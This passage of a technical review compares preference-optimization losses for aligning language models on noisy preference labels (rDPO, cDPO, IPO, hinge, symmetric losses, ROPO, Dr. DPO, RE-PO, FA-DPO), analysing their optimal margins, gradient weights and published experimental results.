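| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean labels at every checkpoint. The order of the other methods is less certain, since DPO's own score fell by 0.21 and recovered by 0.16 in the course of one run.

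The setup favoured rDPO in a way that real preferences would not. Before the flips, the label always named the response with the higher score, so every true preference was certain and the correct margin was infinite. rDPO suits such data because it pushes margins up without limit. The other losses had finite optima. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's optimal margin is 0.41, or 4 nats after dividing by the experiment's β of 0.1. For cDPO with ε = 0.4, it is 0.08, or 0.8 nats, which changes the odds between two responses by a factor of only 2.2. cDPO may have scored poorly because it held the model so close to its starting point. A smaller β might have helped it, but the paper reports only one value.

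The same correction can also be used to train the separate reward model in RLHF. On the IMDb task, the resulting language model scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for label smoothing and 0.78 for the uncorrected loss. Smoothing helped here but hurt in the DPO comparison. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can move the language model far even when differences in reward are small, whereas in DPO a small margin directly limits how far the model moves.

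A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, whose flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried ε from 0.1 to 0.4 with rDPO and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. They then measured each trained model's win rate, which is how often another language model preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones. For Llama-2-7b, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate improved on the starting model's by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The order was the same for gpt2-large, with smaller gains of 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The paper gives no error bars, and cDPO used the ε that worked best for rDPO.

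Neither experiment tests overoptimization, which would require measuring true quality at increasing distances from the reference model. The paper reports no KL divergence for any of its models. The IMDb reward might reveal a decline in sentiment, but a model that wrote the same positive sentence every time could still score 0.99. The dialogue experiment reports win rates for only one final model per method, so it cannot show whether quality had peaked earlier. Because rDPO allows larger margins than DPO at the same β, it probably also moved further from the reference model in KL divergence.

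### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee for rDPO holds only for a known flip rate, and in practice ε is a guess. If the recorded share for A is s and the loss uses an assumed rate e, the rDPO optimum predicts a preference of

(s − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the example with a recorded share of 74% and a true flip rate of 20%, the assumed rate has this effect:

| Assumed flip rate | Predicted preference for A | Margin |
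|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.15 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.26 or more | 100% | infinite |

Overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. Setting ε 0.05 too low makes the margin 0.5 too small, while setting it 0.05 too high makes the margin 1.7 too large. Once the assumed rate reaches the share of labels for B, the margin grows without bound. This pair's labels are not enough to determine the true flip rate, because a true preference of 80% with 10% of labels flipped would also produce a recorded share of 74%.

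Natarajan and colleagues reported that their method was "fairly robust" to misjudged rates. On six standard datasets, accuracy with rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4 mostly stayed close to accuracy with the correct rates. But accuracy depends only on the sign of a prediction, and a wrong ε below one half changes the size of the optimal margin without changing its sign. In DPO, the size of the margin determines how far the language model moves from the reference model, so a wrong ε that doesn't hurt accuracy can still be harmful.

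A more recent claim that overestimates do no damage depends on a strong assumption. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the loss

−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

Apart from a constant, this is the exact loss under flip noise. The paper proves that the loss keeps the correct optimum when the assumed flip rate is above the true one, and contrasts it with rDPO on this point. However, the proof assumes that every true preference is certain, so the correct margin is infinite, and overestimating ε also gives an infinite margin. On a pair where 90% of people prefer A, the same overestimate can give an infinite margin when the correct one is 2.20. In both cases, rDPO has the same optimum as this loss. The loss has the practical advantage of discounting labels that strongly contradict the model.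 With ε = 0.1, its gradient weight peaks at 0.5, at a margin of −1.1.

Published estimates of the flip rate vary too widely to be much help in choosing ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while Wang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40%. Across these ranges, the rDPO bonus grows 36-fold, from 0.056 at ε = 0.05 to 2 at ε = 0.4. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair instead of using a single rate.

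ε is usually tuned on held-out data, but the rDPO loss cannot be the criterion, because raising ε lowers the loss on every pair with a positive margin. Held-out accuracy, which Chowdhury and colleagues used, mostly ignores the size of the margins, which ε controls. The exact loss under flip noise would be a better criterion, since it measures how well each candidate ε and the model trained with it predict the recorded labels.

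## Hinge and squared losses that stop at a target margin

Conservative DPO derives its target margin from an assumed flip rate. SLiC's hinge loss and IPO's squared loss don't need that assumption, because they stop decreasing at a margin that is chosen directly. Stopping there limits memorization, but both losses apply the same target to correct and incorrect labels.

### Full push, then none

SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, began without a reference model. Its loss on a pair was

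max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)),

plus a second term that kept up the probability of a known good response. The first term reaches zero when the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, brought this loss into line with DPO. They measured both probabilities against the reference model and rescaled the loss so that the target became 1:

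max(0, 1 − m).

They left out the second term, which had not significantly improved their results. They describe DPO as logistic regression on preferences and the hinge version as the corresponding support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero on every example it already separates by a wide enough margin.

The gradient weight is 1 at every margin below the target and 0 above it, so a pair just short of the target gets the same weight as one the model ranks badly wrong. A pair past the target contributes no gradient, so its margin can still grow if training on other pairs raises it, whereas cDPO would pull it back. At β = 0.1 the target is a log-ratio gap of 10 nats. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.05 by default, which doubles the gap to 20 nats.

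### A push that reverses

Azar and colleagues derived the squared loss by changing the objective. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the average log-odds that a response wins a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a unanimous preference can outweigh any penalty. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still affects the policy when a preference is unanimous.

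To turn this into a loss on pairs, Azar and colleagues give the log-ratio gap h a target of 1/β when the first response wins and 0 when it loses. (They write τ for β.) Each recorded comparison counts twice, once with the winner listed first and once with the loser first, and the two terms combine:

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

IPO is therefore a regression that pulls every pair's gap towards 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. The gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to the distance from this target, so it shrinks to zero as the gap reaches the target and changes sign beyond it.

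If a share p of many raters prefers response A, the gap that minimizes the loss is (p − ½)/β. At β = 0.1, moving a preference from 50% to 60% raises this gap by 1 nat, and moving it from 99% to 100% raises it by 0.1 nats. Because the gap is linear in p, the loss removes the reward for extra certainty that Azar and colleagues objected to in DPO.

In their two-response example with unanimous raters, DPO ruled out the loser at every β. IPO instead gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 when β is 10, 0.62 when it is 1 and 0.99 when it is 0.1. In the three-response experiment, DPO put all the probability on the top response, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model under strong regularization. Minimizing the IPO loss with β at 1 gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. The response that never won a comparison also kept some probability under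 IPO, though less as β fell.

A further example, with four responses and partly circular preferences, is less convincing. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks the response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO picks one that loses to two of the others but beats the third 99% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to that 99% win rate. But when all comparisons are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total win rates, and the response IPO picks has the highest total. The minimum of the DPO loss should favour it too, so the reported difference needs another explanation. None of these experiments involved a language model.

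### Where each loss stops

Papers scale the IPO loss in different ways, some of which change its target. *Cal-DPO* (2024) keeps the original form, (h − 1/(2β))², which has a target of 5 nats at β = 0.1. The form (m − 1)², which fits the general scheme of Tang and colleagues, raises the target to 10 nats. Multiplying the original by β² gives (m − ½)², which keeps the target at 5 nats but makes the gradient 100 times smaller. The Adam optimizer largely cancels the difference in gradient scale, but not the difference in target.

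Averaging over tokens matters far more. In a March 2026 edition of the TRL manual, Hugging Face describes an IPO loss that averages the log-probabilities over a response's tokens, whereas DPO adds them up. A target of 5 nats then applies per token, which amounts to 1,000 nats for two responses of 200 tokens each. Training would hardly ever reach that total, so the loss would barely limit the margin unless β were much larger. The formula of Azar and colleagues does not average over tokens. In the August 2026 edition, Hugging Face equates β with the paper's τ and no longer mentions averaging.

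The table compares the best log-ratio gaps, in nats, for a single pair at β = 0.1, with IPO in its original form. The last row also applies to a pair with only one label.

| Share preferring A | IPO | Hinge | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 3 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 10 | 21 | 46 |
| 100% | 5 | 10 or more | 22 | no limit |

If more than half of the labels favour A, the hinge loss has its minimum at the target margin, however narrow the majority. At that margin, the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 22,000. Under IPO, a stronger preference still leads to a larger margin, but the differences are compressed. For a pair with one label, the cDPO target allows more than four times the gap that IPO does. An experiment that compares the losses at one value of β therefore compares their stopping points as well as their shapes.

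### What happens to a flipped pair

A target margin changes the right-hand side of the loss curve, where the model agrees with the label. If a pair's label is flipped and the model ranks the pair against that label, the pair lies on the left-hand side. The gradient weights below use (m − ½)² as the IPO loss.

| Margin m | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 1 | 21 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 1 | 11 |
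| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −9 |

At a margin of −5, a flipped pair has nearly the maximum weight under DPO and the same weight as any other pair below the target margin under the hinge loss. Under IPO, its weight is 11 times that of a pair at the start of training and keeps growing as the margin falls. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same pattern from the gradients of the two losses. Such extreme margins are rare in practice under IPO because it keeps the model close to the reference. If the correct pairs are at their target margin of 0.5, their weight is zero, while a similar pair with a flipped label has a margin near −0.5 and a weight of 2.

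A cap on correct pairs therefore does not protect against mislabelled ones, and it can increase their share of the gradient. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are flipped, and that training with the hinge loss has brought 850 of the 900 correct pairs past the target. Only the other 150 pairs still contribute to the gradient, and two thirds of them are mislabelled, compared with a tenth at the start.

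Similar pairs share parameters, which limits the effect of flipped labels here as it does in DPO. When a flipped label pulls the margins of similar, correctly labelled pairs below the target, the gradients from those pairs start to raise the margins again. If all pairs had the same margin and 10% of the labels were flipped, the hinge loss would still settle at its full target and IPO at 80% of its own.

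### Adding the flip correction

The rDPO correction works differently on IPO and DPO. Averaged over many labels, uniform flips multiply every IPO gap by 1 − 2ε, whether the preference is weak or strong. The correction undoes this shrinkage exactly by dividing the target by the same factor, which is equivalent to running ordinary IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 10%, correcting IPO with β = 0.1 is the same as lowering β to 0.08, which gives a target of 6.25 nats. Anyone who tunes β for IPO on noisy data may therefore already have made the correction without estimating ε, but no single β could repair every pair with DPO. At the 40% flip rate of the IMDb experiment, uncorrected IPO with β = 0.1 would settle at a gap of 1 nat, which may help explain its low scores there.

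For the hinge loss, the correction gives

[(1 − ε) max(0, 1 − m) − ε max(0, 1 + m)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, the gradient weight is 1.125 below a margin of −1, 1.25 between −1 and 1, and 0.125 at every margin above 1. Because the weight above 1 never falls to zero, training keeps pushing the margin up, as it does in rDPO. For a single pair with many labels, the correction brings no offsetting benefit, because the uncorrected loss already has its minimum at the target whenever the flips leave the majority label unchanged. The correction could still help where different pairs compete for the same parameters, since on average it restores the balance between them that clean labels would give.

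### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

All these targets apply to the change from the reference model, so a pair can reach its target and still have the wrong order. The raw gap is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and training adds h to the reference model's raw gap. If that gap starts at −20 nats and β = 0.1, a pair with one label ends at −15 under IPO and can stop at −10 under the hinge loss. In both cases the rejected response is still far more probable. cDPO stops at +2. DPO never stops, but its progress on such pairs is slow because its gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the order changes.

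Such pairs are common. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the raw gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of the UltraFeedback dataset and found a standard deviation of 47 nats. They calculated that the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 would leave 45.5% of the pairs in the wrong order. If the raw gaps were normally distributed and matched both figures, about 41% of all pairs would still be in the wrong order at IPO's target, 37% at the hinge target and 28% at cDPO's.

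The 45.5% figure depends on how much reward separates the two responses. Yang and colleagues report an average gap of 0.20 nats after dividing by β, which is a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would mean raters preferred the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. The scores are evidently not on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 45.5% is in effect the share of pairs that the reference model already ranks against the label. A better reference model lowers this share little. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) still found that a Llama-3-8B model already aligned with SimPO ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs against the label.

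Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the reward fit has a finite solution. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the RLHF optimum puts every pair in the right order. They acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimum favours. With many labels per pair, both methods can leave a rejected response more probable, a compromise that the KL penalty is meant to produce. The two optima differ when labels are unanimous and DPO's margin has no limit, which is the memorization problem again.

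It is also unclear how much the raw order matters. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one will often be less probable, however good it is. Yuan and colleagues treat the raw order as determining what the model produces, but a deployed model generates a new response rather than choosing between two recorded ones.

### Two remedies

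Yuan and colleagues change one term of the DPO loss. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference model's raw gap with zero whenever it is negative, so the margin becomes

β × (trained model's raw gap − max(0, reference model's raw gap)).

When the reference model favours the chosen response, the loss is the same as in DPO. On other pairs, the margin is positive only if the policy itself favours the chosen response. A pair with a reference gap of −50 nats therefore starts at a margin of −5 instead of 0, and its initial gradient weight rises from 0.5 to 0.993.

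With the same starting model and settings, HyPO beat DPO in 55.9% of judged comparisons. The share of evaluation pairs in the right raw order rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, leaving about 40% in the wrong order. HyPO's headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks also depends on a stronger reference model and a fixed extra offset of 10 nats. On Llama-3 models, the full method scored 8.9 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points, so clipping alone accounts for slightly more than half of the gain.

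Constrained preference optimization (CPO), the method of Yang and colleagues, adds a reward for large raw gaps to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes DPO with an offset subtracted from each margin:

γ × (1/ref(chosen) + 1/ref(rejected)).

The formula cannot work as printed for whole responses. If a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −1 per token, the offset at the paper's setting of γ = 0.25 exceeds 10⁸⁶, and every pair would keep its full gradient throughout training. The experiments presumably used per-token probabilities or some other rescaling.

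CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO, 26.9% for IPO and 22.9% for SLiC. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead over DPO was only 0.6 points, or 1.5 after a correction for length. Yang and colleagues deliberately built bad reference models by fine-tuning on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. CPO's length-corrected win rates were 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. This is the best evidence that a poor reference model hurts DPO and that an offset can partly compensate for it.

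The two papers disagree about clipping. Yang and colleagues tested it as a baseline and got a length-corrected win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. The only DPO scores they give from the same judge come from the runs with deliberately bad reference models, so with the ordinary reference model the baseline may still have improved on DPO. They also propose a second method, E-CPOC, which requires a minimum raw gap γ for every pair and for which they prove their strongest guarantees. Its loss replaces the reference gap r with

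(1/τ) log(exp(τr) + exp(τγ)),

where τ sets how sharp the transition is. This is algebraically identical to the smoothed version of HyPO. The method with the best guarantees is therefore a soft form of the baseline that did worse, and Yang and colleagues have not tested it.

Both remedies rely on the labels being mostly right. Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify the noise when the reference model ranks a mislabeled pair correctly, and Yang and colleagues did not flip any training labels in their bad-reference experiments. When a pair has only one label, the reference model's ranking is often the only other evidence about which response is better, and clipping discards that evidence when it contradicts the label.

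## Losses that discount contested pairs

HyPO increases a pair's weight when the reference model's ranking contradicts the label. Another family of losses reduces a pair's weight when the trained model's own ranking strongly contradicts the label, on the premise that this is evidence of a flipped label. Unlike target margins, these losses change the left tail of the loss curve. Every margin starts at 0, so all pairs begin with the same weight, and any later evidence against a label comes from training on other pairs.

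### When flips leave the minimum unchanged

Noisy-label theory offers a simple test of whether uniform flips can mislead a loss g. Add the loss for a label to the loss for the same label reversed. If the sum is a constant K at every margin,

g(m) + g(−m) = K,

then the average loss under a flip rate of ε is

(1 − ε) g(m) + ε g(−m) = (1 − 2ε) g(m) + εK.

When g(m) + g(−m) is constant, flipped labels shrink the expected loss and add a constant, which leaves the minimum in place as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. Training therefore doesn't require knowing ε. The rDPO correction would only rescale such a loss and shift it by a constant, so it is unnecessary. The table shows g(m) + g(−m) for six losses.

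| Loss | g(m) | Sum at m = 0 | Sum at m = 2 | Sum at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −log σ(m) | 1.39 | 2.25 | 5.01 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | 2 | 10 | 52 |
| Sigmoid | σ(−m) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | (1 − m)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last three losses meet the condition. The hinge loss meets it only for margins between −1 and 1.

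Differentiating the condition shows that a symmetric loss has the same gradient weight at m and −m. A label that contradicts the model at a margin of −5 gets the same weight as one that agrees with it at +5, whereas DPO gives the contradicting label more. A symmetric loss can therefore give less weight to settled pairs only if it also gives less weight to contested ones. A convex loss cannot reduce both, because its weight never rises as the margin grows. The only convex symmetric losses are straight lines, such as the unhinged loss, which give every pair the same weight at every margin.

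The price of this robustness is that the minimum no longer reflects how strong a preference is. If a share p of raters prefers response A, the average sigmoid loss is

p − (2p − 1) σ(m).

When p exceeds one half, the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The optimal margin for a 51% majority is therefore infinite, compared with 0.04 under DPO. Label flips cannot distort the strength of a preference because the optimum retains only its direction. In practice, the gradient for a 51% majority is 50 times smaller than for a unanimous one, so a short training run would not increase the margin much. The ramp loss stops increasing the margin at 1, but its optimum does not depend on the size of the majority either.

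### The guarantee for symmetric losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, applied symmetric losses to DPO's margin and called the method SymPO. Their key proposition is that, of any two reward functions, the one with the lower average loss on clean labels also has the lower average loss on noisy ones. This matters when a model cannot fit every pair separately. Under DPO, label flips add ε times the margin to the average loss, which can favour a function with smaller margins even if it ranks the pairs less well.

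Nishimori and colleagues then prove that the policy with the lowest noisy loss earns more true reward, on average, than the reference model. The proof assumes that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward, that the data cover every possible pair of responses, and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. It also requires unlimited data, as they acknowledge, and does not quantify the improvement.

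This second result does little to distinguish symmetric losses from others. Minimizing any "classification-calibrated" loss, a broad class that includes the logistic loss, gives the correct ranking, and flipping labels with probability below one half doesn't change which response in each pair most labels favor. By the same reasoning, plain DPO on noisy labels would also improve on the reference model.

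Nishimori and colleagues extend their proposition to lopsided noise, as when an annotator favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's whatever their quality. They argue that swapping the order in which a pair lists its responses turns two different flip rates into one average rate. The argument seems to need a further condition, which their own example does not meet. If GPT-4's answer is truly better in 45% of pairs, and annotators flip 40% of the labels that should favour GPT-3.5 and none of the others, the dataset labels GPT-4's answer as better in 67% of pairs. A reward function that always favours GPT-4's style then has a lower sigmoid loss than one that always favours GPT-3.5's, although clean labels would reverse that order. Swapping the listing order does not help, because every flip still favours GPT-4's answer.

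In their first experiment, small networks learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits in a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs. The labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, so some marked the smaller digit as larger even before any were flipped.

| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
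| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Most of the logistic loss's decline probably comes from the network memorizing wrong labels over a hundred training passes. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it trails the sigmoid and ramp losses by at least seven points at every flip rate, so symmetry alone cannot explain why those two do well. Unlike the unhinged loss, they also reduce the weight on contested pairs.

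The differences were smaller with language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. On the original labels, the sigmoid loss won 63.3% of comparisons and DPO won 60.3%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points when labels were flipped. The significance tests used ten random seeds for generating answers, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

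### ROPO: a weight that peaks at zero

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, had arrived at the sigmoid loss a year earlier by starting from the gradient. They multiplied DPO's weight, σ(−m), by σ(m), the model's probability for the recorded label, to get

σ(m) σ(−m).

The loss σ(−m), where m is the margin, is one minus the model's probability for the label. The size of its gradient with respect to m is σ(m)σ(−m), an even function that peaks at 0.25 when m is 0 and falls to 0.0066 at both −5 and +5. Liang and colleagues prove that flipping labels at any uniform rate below one half leaves the minimizer of this loss unchanged, and that DPO and IPO lack this property.

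ROPO trains on a weighted sum of the sigmoid loss and the DPO loss, because the discount can hold back learning on clean data. The theorem does not cover this sum, since the DPO loss is not symmetric, but adding the DPO loss restores a finite optimum where labels disagree. With ten parts sigmoid loss to one part DPO, the best margin for a 74% majority is 3.0, compared with 1.05 under DPO and infinity under the sigmoid loss alone. In the paper's ablation, the sigmoid loss alone beat the best baseline in most settings, and adding the DPO loss improved results further. Later versions of ROPO also filter suspect samples and generate new ones.

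The clearest results come from training GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. In comparisons judged by the language model Qwen-Max, ROPO beat the starting model 82.3% of the time with the original labels and 71.2% with 40% of labels flipped. DPO fell from 73.2% to 46.7%, and cDPO from 69.7% to 49.3%. Human judges compared ROPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 posts and preferred ROPO's 71% of the time with no added flips and 80% with 40% flipped. On the helpful-harmless data, flipping 40% of labels did not lower DPO's score (58.3% without added flips, 59.2% with them), so that experiment is a weak test of whether another loss is more robust.

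Liang and colleagues also tested the discount's assumption that wrongly labeled pairs tend to have lower margins. After one pass over the helpful-harmless data with 20% of labels flipped, flipped pairs had markedly lower margins than correct ones. At 40%, the two distributions were closer together. The margin therefore helps identify wrong labels, but it becomes less useful as they become more common.

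A further test added 80,000 pairs labeled by Qwen-Max. ROPO's score rose from 82.3% to 86.6% and DPO's from 73.2% to 78.4%. Because Qwen-Max also judged the results, part of both gains may reflect its biases.

### Dr. DPO: a favourable case with a worst-case name

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reached almost the same loss from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average DPO loss with

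−β′ log(average of exp(log σ(m) / β′)).

The new setting β′ controls how strongly the loss distinguishes between pairs and is separate from β. In the gradient, each pair keeps its DPO weight, σ(−m), but gains a multiplier,

σ(m)^(1/β′) / average of σ(m)^(1/β′).

The multiplier falls as a pair's loss rises, and at β′ = 1 it is proportional to σ(m). The table gives the resulting gradient weights before they are divided by the average, which is the same for every pair.

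| Margin m | DPO | β′ = 2 | β′ = 1 | β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.081 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.304 | 0.105 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |

Dr. DPO reduces to DPO when β′ is very large. At the default value of 1, the logarithm and the exponential inside the average cancel, and the loss becomes −log(average of σ(m)). The average of σ(m) is one minus the average sigmoid loss, so over a full dataset the same policy minimizes both Dr. DPO and the pure ROPO loss. On small batches, the two gradients differ only by a factor common to the whole batch.

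Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 therefore shares the sigmoid loss's tolerance of uniform flips, and also its infinite optimal margin for any majority. When β′ is above 1, the optimal margin is finite but larger than DPO's by a factor of β′/(β′ − 1), whereas cDPO's is smaller than DPO's. If 80% of raters prefer A, Dr. DPO's optimal margin at β′ = 2 is 2.77, twice DPO's 1.39.

Dr. DPO trains on the distribution of pairs that the model already fits best, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimizing against worst-case pairs. Ordinary DRO trains the model on the distribution with the highest loss among those close to the observed data. The derivation of Dr. DPO also takes a maximum over nearby distributions, but it maximizes the log-likelihood, log σ(m), which is high when the loss is low.

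In Wu and colleagues' toy example, one correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and one flipped pair has −1.0. At β′ = 0.1 the formula gives them weights of about 2 and 0, which Wu and colleagues call a worst-case distribution. A true worst-case distribution would put the weight on the flipped pair, because its loss is higher. Giving more weight to pairs the model already fits is a reasonable response to flipped labels, but it does not provide the protection that DRO promises. By Jensen's inequality, the Dr. DPO loss never exceeds the average DPO loss on the same data. It therefore cannot be an upper bound on the loss under every nearby distribution, since the observed distribution is one of them, although a theorem in the paper suggests that it is. Losses that do train against the worst case give more weight to hard pairs, including flipped ones.

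Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the helpful-harmless data. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs and used GPT-4 to judge win rate against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

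Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, even though its accuracy fell by more than seven. No theory of label noise predicts this, so the 12.7-point lead over DPO in the last column probably overstates the benefit. The accuracy lead is steadier, at 2.6 points without added flips and 3.6 points with 40% flipped. On the larger Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and DPO 59.1%.

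Wu and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the reference model, which few papers on noisy preferences report. With 40% of labels flipped and β at 0.1, it was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO. Dr. DPO's higher win rate did not come from moving further from the reference model, even though its theoretical optimum has larger margins.

### Reliability by annotator

The sigmoid loss and Dr. DPO weight each label by its margin alone. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the annotator's labeling record. It assumes that annotator k reports the true preference with probability η and the reverse otherwise, so each annotator has a separate flip rate of 1 − η.

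Training alternates between two steps, following the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The first step computes a confidence w that each label is right. With DPO as the underlying loss, Bayes' rule gives

log(w / (1 − w)) = m + log(η / (1 − η)).

If η is 0.9 and the margin is −5, w is 0.057. At a margin of 0, where training starts, w is simply 0.9. The second step updates the policy on

w L(m) + (1 − w) L(−m),

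which is cDPO with a different ε for every label, and moves each annotator's η towards the average w of that person's labels. In practice both updates happen batch by batch, with a running average for η.

With w held fixed during the update, the gradient weight is w − σ(m), which is positive for any annotator who is right more often than wrong (η above one half). In the example it is 0.057 − 0.007 = 0.05. The gradient from a suspect label therefore shrinks but keeps its sign, contrary to Cao and colleagues' claim that the loss reverses direction and pushes towards the true preference once w approaches zero. The exact loss under flip noise gives the same weight when ε is 0.1, so each policy update follows that loss, with the flip rate learned separately for each annotator.

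The method also works with losses other than DPO by turning each loss g into a preference probability, σ(g(−m) − g(m)). This changes IPO substantially. In IPO's original form the difference is 2h/β, so the robust version is a logistic loss with a coefficient of 20 per nat at β = 0.1, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The target of 5 nats disappears, although the high coefficient keeps the policy very close to the reference model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind.

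*RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) proves that its reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy's predictions already match the true preference probabilities and training uses the full dataset at once. The abstract states both conditions. A policy that has memorized its labels violates the first condition badly. It agrees with nearly all of them, so every w, and then every η, approaches 1, and the loss reduces to plain DPO. The noise model also assumes that everyone shares one underlying preference, so an annotator with consistent minority tastes would look unreliable.

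On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised the win rates of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models by up to 7.0 points over the standard versions of DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO. CPO here is a reference-free loss, not the constrained method of Yang and colleagues with the same abbreviation. Cao and colleagues also report gains on MultiPref, a dataset with several real annotators. MultiPref is a more relevant test because RE-PO can learn a separate reliability for each annotator.

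### Reliability by pair

Many datasets do not record who labelled what. Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method of *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a flip probability for each pair from its content. The paper attributes flips to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering. A logistic regression predicts the chance of a flip from the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. Long or unlikely text, for instance, may be harder to judge. The policy trains on the exact loss under flip noise with this pair-specific ε, and its gradient weight is

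σ(−m) × (1 − 2ε) σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε) σ(m) + ε].

This weight equals DPO's at ε = 0 and is zero at ε = ½. Above ½ it is negative, so training pushes the model towards the rejected response. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a label, unlike the sigmoid loss and Dr. DPO.

Two theorems support the method. The first shows that training with the correct flip probabilities gives the policy the same optimum as training on clean labels. The second shows that the flip model's estimates converge quickly if the policy is accurate. Neither theorem covers a run in which both the policy and the flip probabilities start out wrong.

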